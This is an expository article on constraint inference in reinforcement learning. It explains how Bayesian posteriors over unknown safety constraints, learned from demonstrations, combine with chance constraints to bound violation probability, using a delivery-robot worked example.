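# Chance Constraints on Inferred Safety Constraints: Bounding the Posterior Probability of a Violation

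## Unknown safety constraints and the idea of bounding their violation

A safety constraint is a rule about which situations an agent, such as a robot or a self-driving car, must stay out of. Designers often cannot write such a rule down in full, so the agent has to infer it, usually from examples of people doing the task properly or from feedback on its own behaviour. This usually leaves several candidate rules, each with some probability of being the true one. Under a chance constraint, the agent may follow any plan whose probability of breaking the true rule is no higher than a level the designer chose beforehand, such as 5%. The approach combines constraint learning, a branch of robotics and machine learning, with chance-constrained programming, which comes from operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling).

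### Agents, policies and forbidden states

Models of an agent that acts over time usually start from the *Markov decision process*. For example, the agent might be a delivery robot on one floor of an office building, with the floor plan divided into cells. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's cell. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as moving one cell north. The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this chance depends only on the present state and action. A reward function scores each step, for example with a bonus for delivering the parcel and a small deduction for every move. A run ends after $T$ steps, and $T$ is called the *horizon*.

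A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. A *trajectory*, written $\tau$, is the record of a single run, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T$. One policy can produce many trajectories, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability of each as

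$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting state. Each step then contributes the probability that the policy picks the action taken and the probability that this action leads to the next state. If the robot has a fixed starting cell, always moves as commanded, and follows a policy with one action per state, every factor is 0 or 1. Only one trajectory is then possible, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a route.

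Without safety constraints, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Safety constraints restrict which policies are admissible. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways to write that restriction. One of the most popular is a set of unsafe states that the agent should not visit, which suits a robot in a hazardous place such as a disaster site. For the delivery robot, the set might contain the stairwell, where it would fall. Some authors instead require a function $c(s,a)$ to satisfy $c(s,a) \le 0$ at every step, which is much the same because the forbidden region is wherever $c$ is positive.

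### Why an agent may have to infer the constraint

All of this assumes that someone can list the forbidden states. A stairwell is easy to list, but the right gap between cars when merging onto a highway is much harder to specify. In this example from Liu and colleagues, a short gap is acceptable in good weather with slow, dense traffic, while fast traffic in bad weather calls for a longer one. Drivers know this from experience but would struggle to turn it into a formula. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that people follow constraints "too numerous and complex to be specified completely".

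People can often supply a demonstration, from which a learner can infer constraints. If an expert who wants the shortest path from start to goal takes a detour, something on the direct path must be off limits. Liu and colleagues describe a procedure that applies this reasoning repeatedly in a grid world. The learner computes its best path under the constraints inferred so far and compares it with the expert's path. It then marks as infeasible a region that only its own path enters and replans, until the two paths agree.

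In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) also start from the difficulty of engineering constraints by hand, and use a more elaborate version of the detour argument. Their method generates imaginary trajectories that are close to the expert's but would have earned more reward, and treats the expert's choice not to follow them as evidence that they break a constraint. Nobody has to execute an unsafe trajectory to get this evidence, which matters for real machines.

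But a detour indicates only that something on the direct path is off limits, not which cell it is or how far the unsafe region extends on the side the expert never went near. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, call this the unidentifiability of the constraint. Often, infinitely many constraints explain the same demonstration equally well. In one of their illustrations, the unknown obstacle is a box and the data don't determine its upper edges, so boxes of many sizes remain possible.

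A *constraint hypothesis* $\theta$ is one candidate for the true safety constraint. One of the hypotheses is true, but the agent does not know which. The *unsafe set* $U(\theta)$ contains the states that are forbidden if $\theta$ is true. The *constraint posterior* $p(\theta \mid D)$ is the probability distribution over the hypotheses given the data $D$. Bayes' rule gives this posterior from a prior distribution and a model of how the expert behaves.

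### One guess, or every guess

The easiest way to use a posterior over constraints is to pick one representative constraint and plan as if it were certain, but the resulting plan can have a high probability of violation. When $\theta$ is a number, one choice is the posterior mean. Suppose a shelf's load limit is equally likely to be 10 or 20 kilograms. A robot that plans for the mean puts 15 kilograms on the shelf and breaks the limit with probability one half. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) notes that, in general, enforcing a constraint only at the posterior mean does not explicitly control the probability of violating it. Planning for the most probable hypothesis has the same problem. That hypothesis may have a probability of only 0.3, and a plan that respects only that one may fail under all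 the others.

At the opposite extreme, the agent can reject any plan that violates even one hypothesized constraint. This is the right policy when an efficient plan satisfies them all. Chou and colleagues argue that in most realistic settings the set of possible constraints is so large that no plan does. They give the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home, where nobody can guarantee that a given movement is safe unless the demonstrations happened to press up against every one of the many constraints.

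They also compared their planner with alternatives in simulation. A quadrotor with a payload of unknown weight had to fly past an obstacle of partly unknown size after a single demonstration, and no flight could satisfy every remaining hypothesis and still arrive in the time allowed. Chou and colleagues' planner minimized the probability of a violation and replanned when bump or torque sensors detected a problem. It averaged 0.54 violations. A planner that sampled hypotheses and enforced them one after another until no plan was left averaged 1.30. An optimistic planner, which avoided only the states that every hypothesis marks as unsafe and replanned after each violation, averaged 9.10. In another simulation, a maze with five obstacles of uncertain size, a planner confined to states that are safe under every hypothesis reached the goal with a control effort of 6.29, compared with an average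 of 1.28 for a planner that weighed control effort against the probability of safety.

These differences are fairly large, but the test drew its "true" constraints from the same distribution that the planner used. The figures therefore indicate what an agent gains by using correct probabilities, and do not measure what happens when the probabilities are wrong.

### Chance constraints

A *chance constraint* is a requirement that the probability of a violation be at most a chosen level,

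$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \delta,$$

and the *risk level* $\delta$ is the largest violation probability that the designer allows. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, set out the method under that name, following work with Symonds on scheduling the production of heating oil, for which demand depends on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recalled that they wanted a rule to hold "almost all, but not all, the time", since some weather would create a demand that the company could not possibly meet, and since planning for the worst case meant treating the weather as a clairvoyant enemy.

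Go and colleagues give a current example of the same device applied to a posterior. In their problems, such as drug dosing, unknown parameters $\theta$ determine the system's physical or safety limits. They require the decision to respect all the limits with posterior probability at least $\eta$, which is a chance constraint with risk level $\delta = 1 - \eta$. At $\delta = 0$, the plan must respect the limits under every hypothesis that has positive probability, which is the cautious extreme again. As $\delta$ grows, the planner may ignore some hypotheses, provided their total probability is at most $\delta$, and it can choose which ones to ignore so that the plan is as good as possible.

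Much of the field limits an average cost rather than the probability of a violation. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, every step carries a safety cost, and the policy has to maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. Expected costs add up step by step, which makes the problem much easier to solve, but an average can hide rare disasters. A policy that does one unit of damage on every run has the same average as one that does no damage on 99 runs out of 100 and a hundred units on the remaining one, so a limit on the average cannot separate them. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, give this as the reason for requiring instead that the total cost of a run exceed its budget with probability at most $\delta$. They note that the set of admissible policies is then generally not convex, whereas convexity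 makes the average-cost version tractable.

### Two reasons why a violation is uncertain

The probability in $\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \delta$ can come from randomness in the world or from the decision-maker's uncertainty about the safety limits. In the heating-oil problem, it came from the weather. In the problem that Lu and Yi study, the safety cost and its budget are known, but the world's response to the agent's actions varies from run to run. In the posterior version that Go and colleagues use, the limits are already fixed, but the decision-maker doesn't know exactly what they are.

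*Epistemic uncertainty* is doubt about a fixed fact, here which constraint is true. *Dynamics randomness*, which many papers call aleatoric uncertainty, is chance in how the world responds to actions. If a cell is forbidden, the robot violates the constraint every time it drives across that cell, and if the cell is allowed, crossing it is never a violation. On a wet patch of floor, though, the robot may slip on one run and not on the next. More demonstrations can settle which cells are forbidden, but they don't make the robot less likely to slip.

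Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a posterior over constraints captures only epistemic uncertainty, the doubt about what the constraint is. A planner that relies on the posterior alone can therefore be well calibrated about the constraint and still violate it because the dynamics are random. Xu and Liu address this randomness with a risk-sensitive constraint, and they generate extra data to reduce the doubt about the constraint itself.

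### A delivery robot with three routes

In a small example that combines these elements, the delivery robot has to cross the floor of the building. The stairwell is known to be forbidden, and the robot also has a constraint posterior over five hypotheses, based on some demonstrations.

| Hypothesis | Forbidden cells besides the stairwell | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | none | 0.84 |
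| H2 | a, b and c | 0.04 |
| H3 | d | 0.04 |
| H4 | e | 0.04 |
| H5 | f | 0.04 |

The unsafe set is the stairwell alone under H1 and the stairwell plus cells a, b and c under H2, and the table lists the rest. Cells a, b and c are either all forbidden or all allowed, as they would be if a single closed-off area covered them. Cells d, e and f each have their own hypothesis, and at most one of them is forbidden.

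Three routes lead to the goal. Route L crosses cells a, b and c, and route R crosses d, e and f. Route S avoids all six cells but runs beside the stairwell, and the robot slips into it with probability 0.04 on each run along S. On L and R the robot always moves as commanded.

Both extreme approaches lead to awkward choices here. Planning for the most probable hypothesis, H1, treats L and R as perfectly safe and ignores the other 0.16 of the posterior. Requiring a plan that is acceptable under every hypothesis rules out L and R and leaves only S, on which the robot sometimes falls into the one place it knows is forbidden.

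The designer sets the risk level at $\delta = 0.05$. The four less likely hypotheses each have probability 0.04, and the probability of a slip is also 0.04. Each of these is below the risk level. Which of the three routes are safe enough?

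## From demonstrations to a probability distribution over constraints

The answer depends on the probabilities in the table, which the robot has to infer from a record of people moving around the floor. To assign a probability to each hypothesis, it needs a prior and a model of how people choose their routes. Both strongly affect the result, because the record alone leaves the constraint largely undetermined.

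### What safe demonstrations leave open

Many constraints can explain the same detour. In a map from the survey by Liu and colleagues, an expert takes a roundabout path because a strip in the middle is blocked. Cells in the top and bottom rows hardly affect the expert's route, so a learner can explain the path about equally well whether it marks them as forbidden or allowed.

An unvisited cell may therefore be forbidden, or it may just not be worth visiting. If nobody in the robot's record ever entered the store room at the far end of the floor, the likely reason is that no delivery leads past it, but a rule against entering would have produced the same record.

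Safe demonstrations cannot prove that an unvisited cell is allowed. Suppose the expert's route is the best one that the true constraint permits. If every cell the expert never entered were also forbidden, that route would still be permitted and would have fewer competitors, so it would still be the best. The same argument works for any number of demonstrations, so the hypothesis that every unvisited cell is forbidden explains all the safe routes the robot observes.

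Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove a version of this for constraints that cap expected total costs. If the demonstrated policies all satisfy such constraints, so does any mixture that randomly picks one of them to follow. For every other policy, they show that there are rewards and constraints under which all the demonstrators behaved optimally and that policy is unsafe. Safe demonstrations alone therefore guarantee safety only for mixtures of the demonstrated policies. To go beyond these mixtures, an agent has to assign probabilities to the possible constraints.

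The demonstrator's reward is another source of uncertainty. The survey gives an example in which the shortest path earns 10, the next shortest earns 9, and the expert always takes the longer one. Either the shortest path crosses a forbidden state, or the expert dislikes that state enough to subtract more than 1 point. Both explanations fit the demonstrations, but they can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. If the learner infers a penalty of 1.5 points, the short path is worth 8.5. Where the detour earns only 8, an agent with the learned penalty takes the short path, while an agent with the learned constraint still avoids it.

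*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the question of whether a learner could skip separate constraint inference by embedding the constraint in the reward and using a classic algorithm for inferring rewards. This is attractive because inferring constraints separately usually means solving three nested optimization problems. But Lindner and colleagues show that when two demonstrators share a constraint and have different rewards, there may be no single penalty that explains both. Most methods for inferring constraints avoid this problem by assuming that the reward is known, for example that everyone wants the shortest route. The rest of this section makes the same assumption.

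### Bayes's rule and a demonstrator who mostly chooses well

Given a prior $p(\theta)$ over the constraint hypotheses, Bayes's rule for the constraint posterior is

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(D \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')}.$$

The *likelihood* $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that people would have produced the demonstrations $D$ if $\theta$ were the true constraint. Almost all of the modelling goes into this term. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took it from earlier work on inferring rewards. Their demonstrator never breaks the constraint and prefers trajectories with a high reward, but doesn't always pick the best one. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability that the demonstrator follows trajectory $\tau$ is

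$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\kappa R(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)} \ \text{ if } \tau \text{ avoids } U(\theta), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the trajectory, and $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\kappa R}$ over all trajectories that avoid $U(\theta)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter $\kappa \ge 0$ sets how strongly the demonstrator favours high-reward trajectories. At $\kappa = 0$ all permitted trajectories are equally likely, and when $\kappa$ is large the demonstrator almost always takes the best one. This behaviour is usually called *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann-rational*. If the demonstrations are independent, the likelihood of the whole record is the product of the individual probabilities.

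On another floor of the robot's building, only two routes lead from the post room to an office. One goes through a passage and scores 10, and the other goes round it and scores 9. The two hypotheses are that the passage is forbidden, with prior probability 0.1, and that it is allowed. Let $\kappa = 1$.

The robot sees somebody take the detour. If the passage is forbidden, the detour is the only permitted route and has probability 1. If the passage is allowed, the detour has probability $e^9/(e^9 + e^{10})$, which is about 0.27. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the passage is forbidden rises to

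$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.27} \approx 0.29.$$

Each detour multiplies the odds (the probability that the passage is forbidden divided by the probability that it is allowed) by $1 + e^{\kappa (R_{\text{passage}} - R_{\text{detour}})}$, which is about 3.7 here. If the passage is instead a long way round and scores only 4, the factor is about 1.007, so a detour gives almost no evidence that the passage is forbidden.

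| Observed trips that avoid the passage | Probability it is forbidden, if it scores 10 | Probability it is forbidden, if it scores 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Even a hundred trips would raise the last column to only about 0.18. So the model separates forbidden cells from unprofitable ones in the sense that avoiding a tempting cell is strong evidence of a constraint, while avoiding an unattractive one is hardly any evidence and leaves the posterior close to the prior.

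The posterior is sensitive to $\kappa$. After one detour around the tempting passage, the probability that the passage is forbidden is 0.18 at $\kappa = 0$, 0.29 at $\kappa = 1$ and 0.70 at $\kappa = 3$. A wrong value of $\kappa$ distorts the posterior and any safety bound that a planner computes from it.

If the passage is forbidden, a trip through it has probability 0. A single stray trip therefore sets the posterior probability that the passage is forbidden to 0, and later detours cannot raise it. Scobee and Sastry state that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it perfectly.

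### Why the prior carries so much weight

Scobee and Sastry searched for the single most probable constraint and did not compute a posterior. They assumed a uniform prior, so the most probable constraint is the one with the highest likelihood. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so a constraint that permits every demonstration affects the likelihood only through $Z(\theta)$, and the likelihood is highest when $Z(\theta)$ is smallest. The most probable constraint is therefore the one that an unconstrained agent would be most likely to violate, among those that no demonstration violates. Forbidding a cell on a route that nobody would take hardly changes $Z(\theta)$, but forbidding a cell that blocks the routes one would expect people to take makes the demonstrated route much more likely.

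The search is greedy, starting with no constraints and repeatedly adding the one that raises the likelihood most. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Malik and colleagues, extended this formulation to continuous states, where a list of cells no longer works. According to the survey, they trained a neural network to give the probability that an action is permissible in a given state.

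Forbidding one more unvisited cell can only remove terms from $Z(\theta)$, so it never lowers the likelihood. Without a penalty, the search would therefore forbid every cell the demonstrators didn't visit. The survey calls this the trivial solution and describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for each additional forbidden state so that the learner keeps only constraints that help explain the demonstrations.

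In a Bayesian method, the prior has to keep the robot from treating every unvisited cell as forbidden. Suppose every set of forbidden cells is equally probable beforehand, and consider a cell that no demonstration visits. Each hypothesis that allows the cell can be paired with one that forbids it and is otherwise identical, and the second hypothesis has at least as high a likelihood. Summing over all the pairs gives a posterior probability of at least one half that the cell is forbidden. This holds for every unvisited cell, including the store room that no delivery leads past. With a risk level of 0.05, a robot with this prior could never enter a cell that no demonstration visits.

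The delivery robot's table is very different, giving a probability of 0.84 that only the stairwell is forbidden. A posterior like that requires a prior under which forbidden cells are rare. That prior is reasonable for an office floor, but the designer chose it, and the demonstrations can't confirm it for cells that nobody had a reason to use.

### Sampling whole constraint sets

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) replaced the single best constraint with a posterior distribution. In Bayesian inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the method it introduced, each hypothesis pairs a list that marks every state as allowed (0) or forbidden (1) with a penalty for entering a forbidden state. A floor with 100 cells has $2^{100}$ such lists, about $10^{30}$, which is too many to evaluate Bayes's rule for each one.

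The method instead draws samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from an arbitrary hypothesis and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as flipping one cell from allowed to forbidden. In the simplest version, with a uniform prior, it accepts the change if the likelihood rises. If the likelihood falls, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one. After many steps, each hypothesis appears in the samples in proportion to its posterior probability, so a hypothesis with a probability of 0.04 makes up about 4% of the samples.

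Computing the likelihood of each proposal takes the most computation. According to the survey, the algorithm uses dynamic programming to compute how a noisily rational agent would act under the proposed constraint set and penalty, then calculates how probable the expert's actions are for such an agent. This applies the formula above one step at a time, with the agent weighing each action by the reward it can expect from there on, so it also works when actions have random outcomes.

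A finite penalty also keeps one stray trip from ruling out the constraint. If entering the passage when it is forbidden loses 3 points instead of being impossible, the passage is worth 7 when forbidden, and a demonstrator would still use it with probability 0.12, compared with 0.73 if it is allowed. After three detours, the probability that the passage is forbidden is 0.80, and one trip through it lowers this to 0.39 instead of 0. Each detour is slightly weaker evidence than under the hard constraint, where three of them gave 0.85.

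Papadimitriou and colleagues report that their method infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods, which leads to safer policies. They add that it can learn from incomplete trajectories, from isolated state-action pairs, and from suboptimal demonstrators. According to the survey, sampling constraint sets is intractable in continuous state spaces, so the tests are mainly on discrete ones. The survey also describes the method's prior as uninformative. If that means each state starts with even odds of being constrained, the probability for a state the expert had no reason to visit will stay near one half, for the reason given above.

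### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, kept the sampling but used ranked groups of demonstrations as data. A person sorts demonstrations into groups, for example good, bad and very bad, and the learner looks for constraints and penalties that account for the ranking. Three groups of ten demonstrations give 300 comparisons between a better and a worse one, without anyone having to judge each pair.

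The likelihood comes from a standard model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one demonstration to another grows with the difference in their rewards. Papadimitriou and Brown use the average reward per step, since demonstrations differ in length, and add a margin. If $\bar R_i$ and $\bar R_j$ are the average rewards of the better and the worse demonstration and $m$ is the margin between their groups, the model is

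$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{\kappa \bar R_i - m}}{e^{\kappa \bar R_i - m} + e^{\kappa \bar R_j}}.$$

With $m = 0$, the learner only has to make the good demonstration somewhat better than the bad one. A larger margin lowers the probability unless the gap in reward is also large, which pushes the learner toward heavier penalties for the worse group. The margin is added because a plain ranking doesn't show how much worse one thing is than another. Papadimitriou and Brown illustrate this with a grid on which one path is fine, one crosses an orange cell and one crosses a red cell, and red is only slightly worse than orange. The plain model treats the three pairwise preferences as equally strong and fails to recover the large gap between the fine path and the other two. With margins, the person can specify that the first gap is about twice the second.

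Computing this likelihood only requires adding up rewards along the recorded trajectories. The algorithm therefore doesn't need a new policy for every proposal, which was the step that took the most computation in the 2022 method. Papadimitriou and Brown report that it infers constraints with different severities more accurately than existing methods in tests that include a moving point, a robot arm and two simulated walking robots. In the point task, for example, the true penalties are 10 for one region and 100 for the other.

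Bad demonstrations provide information that safe ones can't, because a person has directly marked them as bad. Producing them is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine it means driving into the region the designer wants the machine to avoid.

### A separate distribution for every state and action

Neither sampling whole sets nor listing features suits a problem with many continuous measurements, such as the 113 for one of the simulated robots in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022). The paper uses a variational method, which picks a family of simple distributions and trains a neural network to find the member closest to the true posterior.

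For each state-action pair, the network outputs a *Beta distribution* over the pair's feasibility, a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means clearly permissible and 0 means clearly not. The distribution's two parameters behave roughly like counts of evidence for and against. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of one half, but the first is wide and the second is narrow. The network can therefore represent a pair with little evidence differently from one that is probably borderline.

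The method trains the network to make the expert's trajectories likely, with a penalty for moving away from a prior Beta distribution. To keep this computable, it sums the penalty over state-action pairs, as if each pair had its own posterior. A trajectory's feasibility is the product of the feasibilities of its state-action pairs.

In the benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues added known constraints to simulated robots and a highway driving task so they could check how often the resulting policies violated those constraints. The most useful comparison is with a maximum-entropy method that uses the same likelihood but learns one constraint function instead of a distribution.

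| Task | Runs with a violation, single constraint | Runs with a violation, Beta distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah robot | 40% | 0% |
| Ant robot | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% |
| Walker robot | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer robot | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed limit | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance to other cars | 41% | 31% |

The distribution helps in six of the seven tasks, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to satisfy all the constraints sampled from it. But most of the violation rates are far above any risk level a designer would pick, so a policy trained on an approximate posterior can still be quite unsafe. The advantage also depends on clean data. When Liu and colleagues included demonstrations that broke the rules, violation rates rose for every method, and the method that learns a single constraint was the most robust.

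Two later approaches, which the survey also covers, model uncertainty about the constraint directly. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues attach the Beta distribution to a whole trajectory, and the designer chooses a confidence level. At 95%, their method uses the 5th percentile of the trajectory's feasibility, so it errs toward a constraint that is too strict. More demonstrations narrow the distribution, so a developer can use its width to decide when to stop collecting them. Xu and Liu approximate a distribution over the network's weights by randomly switching off parts of the network. Each resulting version is a complete constraint function.

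### Constraint learning without a posterior

Much of the work in 2026 has aimed to learn constraints from less data, and from less dangerous data. Zhang and colleagues, whose imaginary trajectories the previous section described, also use the mathematical conditions that an optimal trajectory must satisfy. The idea is that if an expert could get more reward by shifting slightly to one side but doesn't, a constraint must be preventing the shift, so the boundary of the unsafe region must run through that point. Earlier work that used these conditions usually needed exact equations for the machine's motion. Zhang and colleagues instead fit a model of the motion to the safe demonstrations, and use it both to check the conditions and to generate the imaginary trajectories.

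When the designer knows the form of the constraint, for example that it is a box of unknown size, a solver can use the same model to find the size directly. Otherwise a neural network represents the constraint. Zhang and colleagues report that, in simulated robot control, their method produces safer behaviour from less data than the leading methods that learn from a fixed dataset. Unlike one of those methods, theirs doesn't need recordings from policies that may have broken the constraint.

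The result is a single constraint function with no probabilities attached, so a planner has no distribution on which to base a chance constraint. Chou and colleagues use similar optimality conditions to build a belief over the sizes and positions of obstacles, which shows that demonstrations can also support a distribution.

### What the planner receives

For planning, the most important difference between these methods is whether the output still contains the information about which states are forbidden together.

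| Method | What it represents | Information about states forbidden together |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search for the most likely constraint | one constraint set | no distribution at all |
| Sampled constraint sets and penalties | many complete sets | kept, if the planner receives the samples |
| Ranked groups of demonstrations | sampled combinations of constrained features | lost in the output, which is the single most probable combination |
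| Beta distribution for each state and action | a separate distribution for each pair | lost |
| Beta distribution for a trajectory | one distribution for each trajectory | only through the whole trajectory |
| Optimality conditions and imaginary trajectories | one constraint function | no distribution at all |

The sampling method of Papadimitriou and colleagues can fall on either side of that distinction. Suppose it returns 100 samples for the delivery robot's floor in the proportions given in the robot's table, so that 4 of them forbid a, b and c together. The survey describes two ways to summarize such samples. The first takes the most probable set, which here forbids only the stairwell. The second averages the samples to get the share that forbid each cell, which is 0.04 for each of the six cells.

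The averaged map is correct for each cell, but many different posteriors lead to the same map. If the robot learns that a is forbidden, the full posterior implies that b and c are also forbidden and that d, e and f are allowed. With only the map, the probabilities for the other five cells stay at 0.04. The Beta distributions have the same limitation because the method draws the feasibility of each state and action separately, and multiplying these feasibilities along a route treats the uncertainty at each step as independent. Routes L and R each cross three cells with a probability of 0.04 on the map, so a planner with only the map can't tell them apart.

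## Violation probabilities for a state, a trajectory and a policy

A designer who sets a risk level of 0.05 must also specify the event whose probability it limits. The event could be that a particular cell is forbidden, that a route crosses at least one forbidden cell, or that the robot enters a forbidden cell at some point while following a policy. For the delivery robot, this choice determines whether route R is admissible. Approximating the probability that a route crosses a forbidden cell can also wrongly rule out route L.

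### Definitions

The *per-state violation probability* of a state $s$ is the posterior probability that $s$ is forbidden,

$$q(s) = \sum_{\theta \,:\, s \in U(\theta)} p(\theta \mid D).$$

The sum runs over the hypotheses whose unsafe set contains $s$. Only H2 forbids cell a, so $q(a) = 0.04$. All five hypotheses forbid the stairwell, so $q = 1$ there.

The *per-trajectory violation probability* of a fixed trajectory $\tau$ is the posterior probability that at least one of its states is forbidden,

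$$q(\tau) = \sum_{\theta \,:\, \tau \text{ enters } U(\theta)} p(\theta \mid D).$$

Each hypothesis counts once in this sum, however many of its forbidden states the trajectory enters.

A policy can produce many trajectories. The *conditional violation probability* $p(\pi, \theta)$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ enters $U(\theta)$ during a run, with the hypothesis held fixed and only the dynamics (and any random choices by the policy) left to vary. The *joint violation probability* averages this over the posterior:

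$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid D)\, p(\pi, \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\, q(\tau).$$

The last expression weights the violation probability of each trajectory by the probability $p(\tau)$ that the policy produces it. It is valid only if $p(\tau)$ is the same whichever hypothesis is true. If an alarm stopped the robot whenever it entered a forbidden cell, $p(\tau)$ would differ between hypotheses, and only the first sum would still hold.

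On routes L and R the robot always moves as commanded, so each route has a single trajectory and $V(\pi) = q(\tau)$. On route S, the probability of a fall is 0.04 under every hypothesis, so $V(\pi)$ is 0.04, all of it from slipping.

The word "joint" has a narrower meaning in stochastic control, which studies systems with random disturbances. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) uses "joint chance constraint" for a limit on the probability that the system is unsafe at least once during a trajectory. It contrasts this with a stage-wise constraint, which limits the probability of being unsafe separately for each time step. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) also calls the joint version "mission-wide". In both papers the safe set is known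 and only the dynamics are random, so "joint" refers only to the time steps. $V(\pi)$ also treats the hypothesis as random, and it reduces to the joint probability in these papers when the posterior puts all its weight on one hypothesis.

### The verdicts on routes L and R

All six doubtful cells have $q(s) = 0.04$, and the other cells on the two routes have $q(s) = 0$. Both routes therefore pass a test that compares each cell's $q(s)$ separately with a limit of 0.05.

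The whole-route probabilities differ. L enters a forbidden cell only under H2, so $q(L) = 0.04$ and L meets the limit. R enters one under H3, H4 and H5, so $q(R) = 0.12$, more than twice the limit.

A planner that has only the per-cell probabilities must estimate the route's violation probability, usually in one of two ways. It can treat the cells as independent and multiply their probabilities of no violation, which gives a violation probability of $1 - 0.96^3 \approx 0.115$ for either route. Or it can use *Boole's inequality*, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This gives an upper bound of 0.12 for either route.

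The planner might also limit the expected number of forbidden cells that the robot enters. On L the robot enters 3 forbidden cells with probability 0.04 and otherwise none, and on R it enters 1 with probability 0.12 and otherwise none, so the expected number is 0.12 on both.

| Quantity compared with 0.05 | Route L | Route R | Routes admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest $q(s)$ on the route | 0.04 | 0.04 | both |
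| $q(\tau)$ | 0.04 | 0.12 | L only |
| Estimate that treats cells as independent | 0.115 | 0.115 | neither |
| Boole's upper bound | 0.12 | 0.12 | neither |
| Expected number of forbidden cells entered | 0.12 | 0.12 | neither |

The other four tests give L and R the same number, so any limit would allow both routes or neither.

### How the doubts about different cells are related

Per-cell probabilities do restrict the probability for a route, though often not tightly enough. If $s$ ranges over the distinct states on the trajectory, then

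$$\max_{s \in \tau} q(s) \;\le\; q(\tau) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_{s \in \tau} q(s)\Big).$$

The lower end applies when every hypothesis that forbids any cell on the route also forbids the riskiest one, as on L. The upper end applies when no hypothesis forbids more than one of the cells, as on R. A route through three cells, each with a violation probability of 0.04, can therefore have a violation probability anywhere from 0.04 to 0.12. The risk level lies inside that range, so the per-cell probabilities don't determine whether the route satisfies the chance constraint.

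It is possible to build up the exact value step by step. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the state at step $t$ is forbidden, given that all earlier states on the route are allowed. Then

$$1 - q(\tau) = \prod_t (1 - r_t).$$

On L, the three cells have $r_t = 0.04$, 0 and 0, because if a is allowed, so are b and c. On R the values are 0.04, 0.0417 and 0.0435. They rise because each allowed cell removes a hypothesis and makes the remaining ones more probable. The product of the factors $1 - r_t$ on R is $0.96 \times 0.958 \times 0.957 = 0.88$, which matches $q(R) = 0.12$. The independence estimate is wrong because it uses $q(s_t)$ in place of $r_t$. But even a robot that checks at every step whether the correct $r_t$ is below 0.05 will drive the whole of R, since every step passes.

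The same problem arises in robot motion planning with known obstacles and noisy motion. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016) points out that adding the collision probabilities of the points along a path treats collisions at different points as mutually exclusive, while multiplying the probabilities of avoiding collision at each point treats them as independent. It also describes a correction to the independence assumption that works better in practice, but whose estimates can still be considerably too high or too low.

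*On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) describes a weaker assumption, under which a collision at one point depends only on what happened at the point before. For the delivery robot, this assumption would give an exact result on L and a nearly exact one on R. On a route that crosses a, then d, then b, it would give a probability of about 0.118 instead of the true 0.08, because the calculation at b uses what happened at d but ignores that a was allowed.

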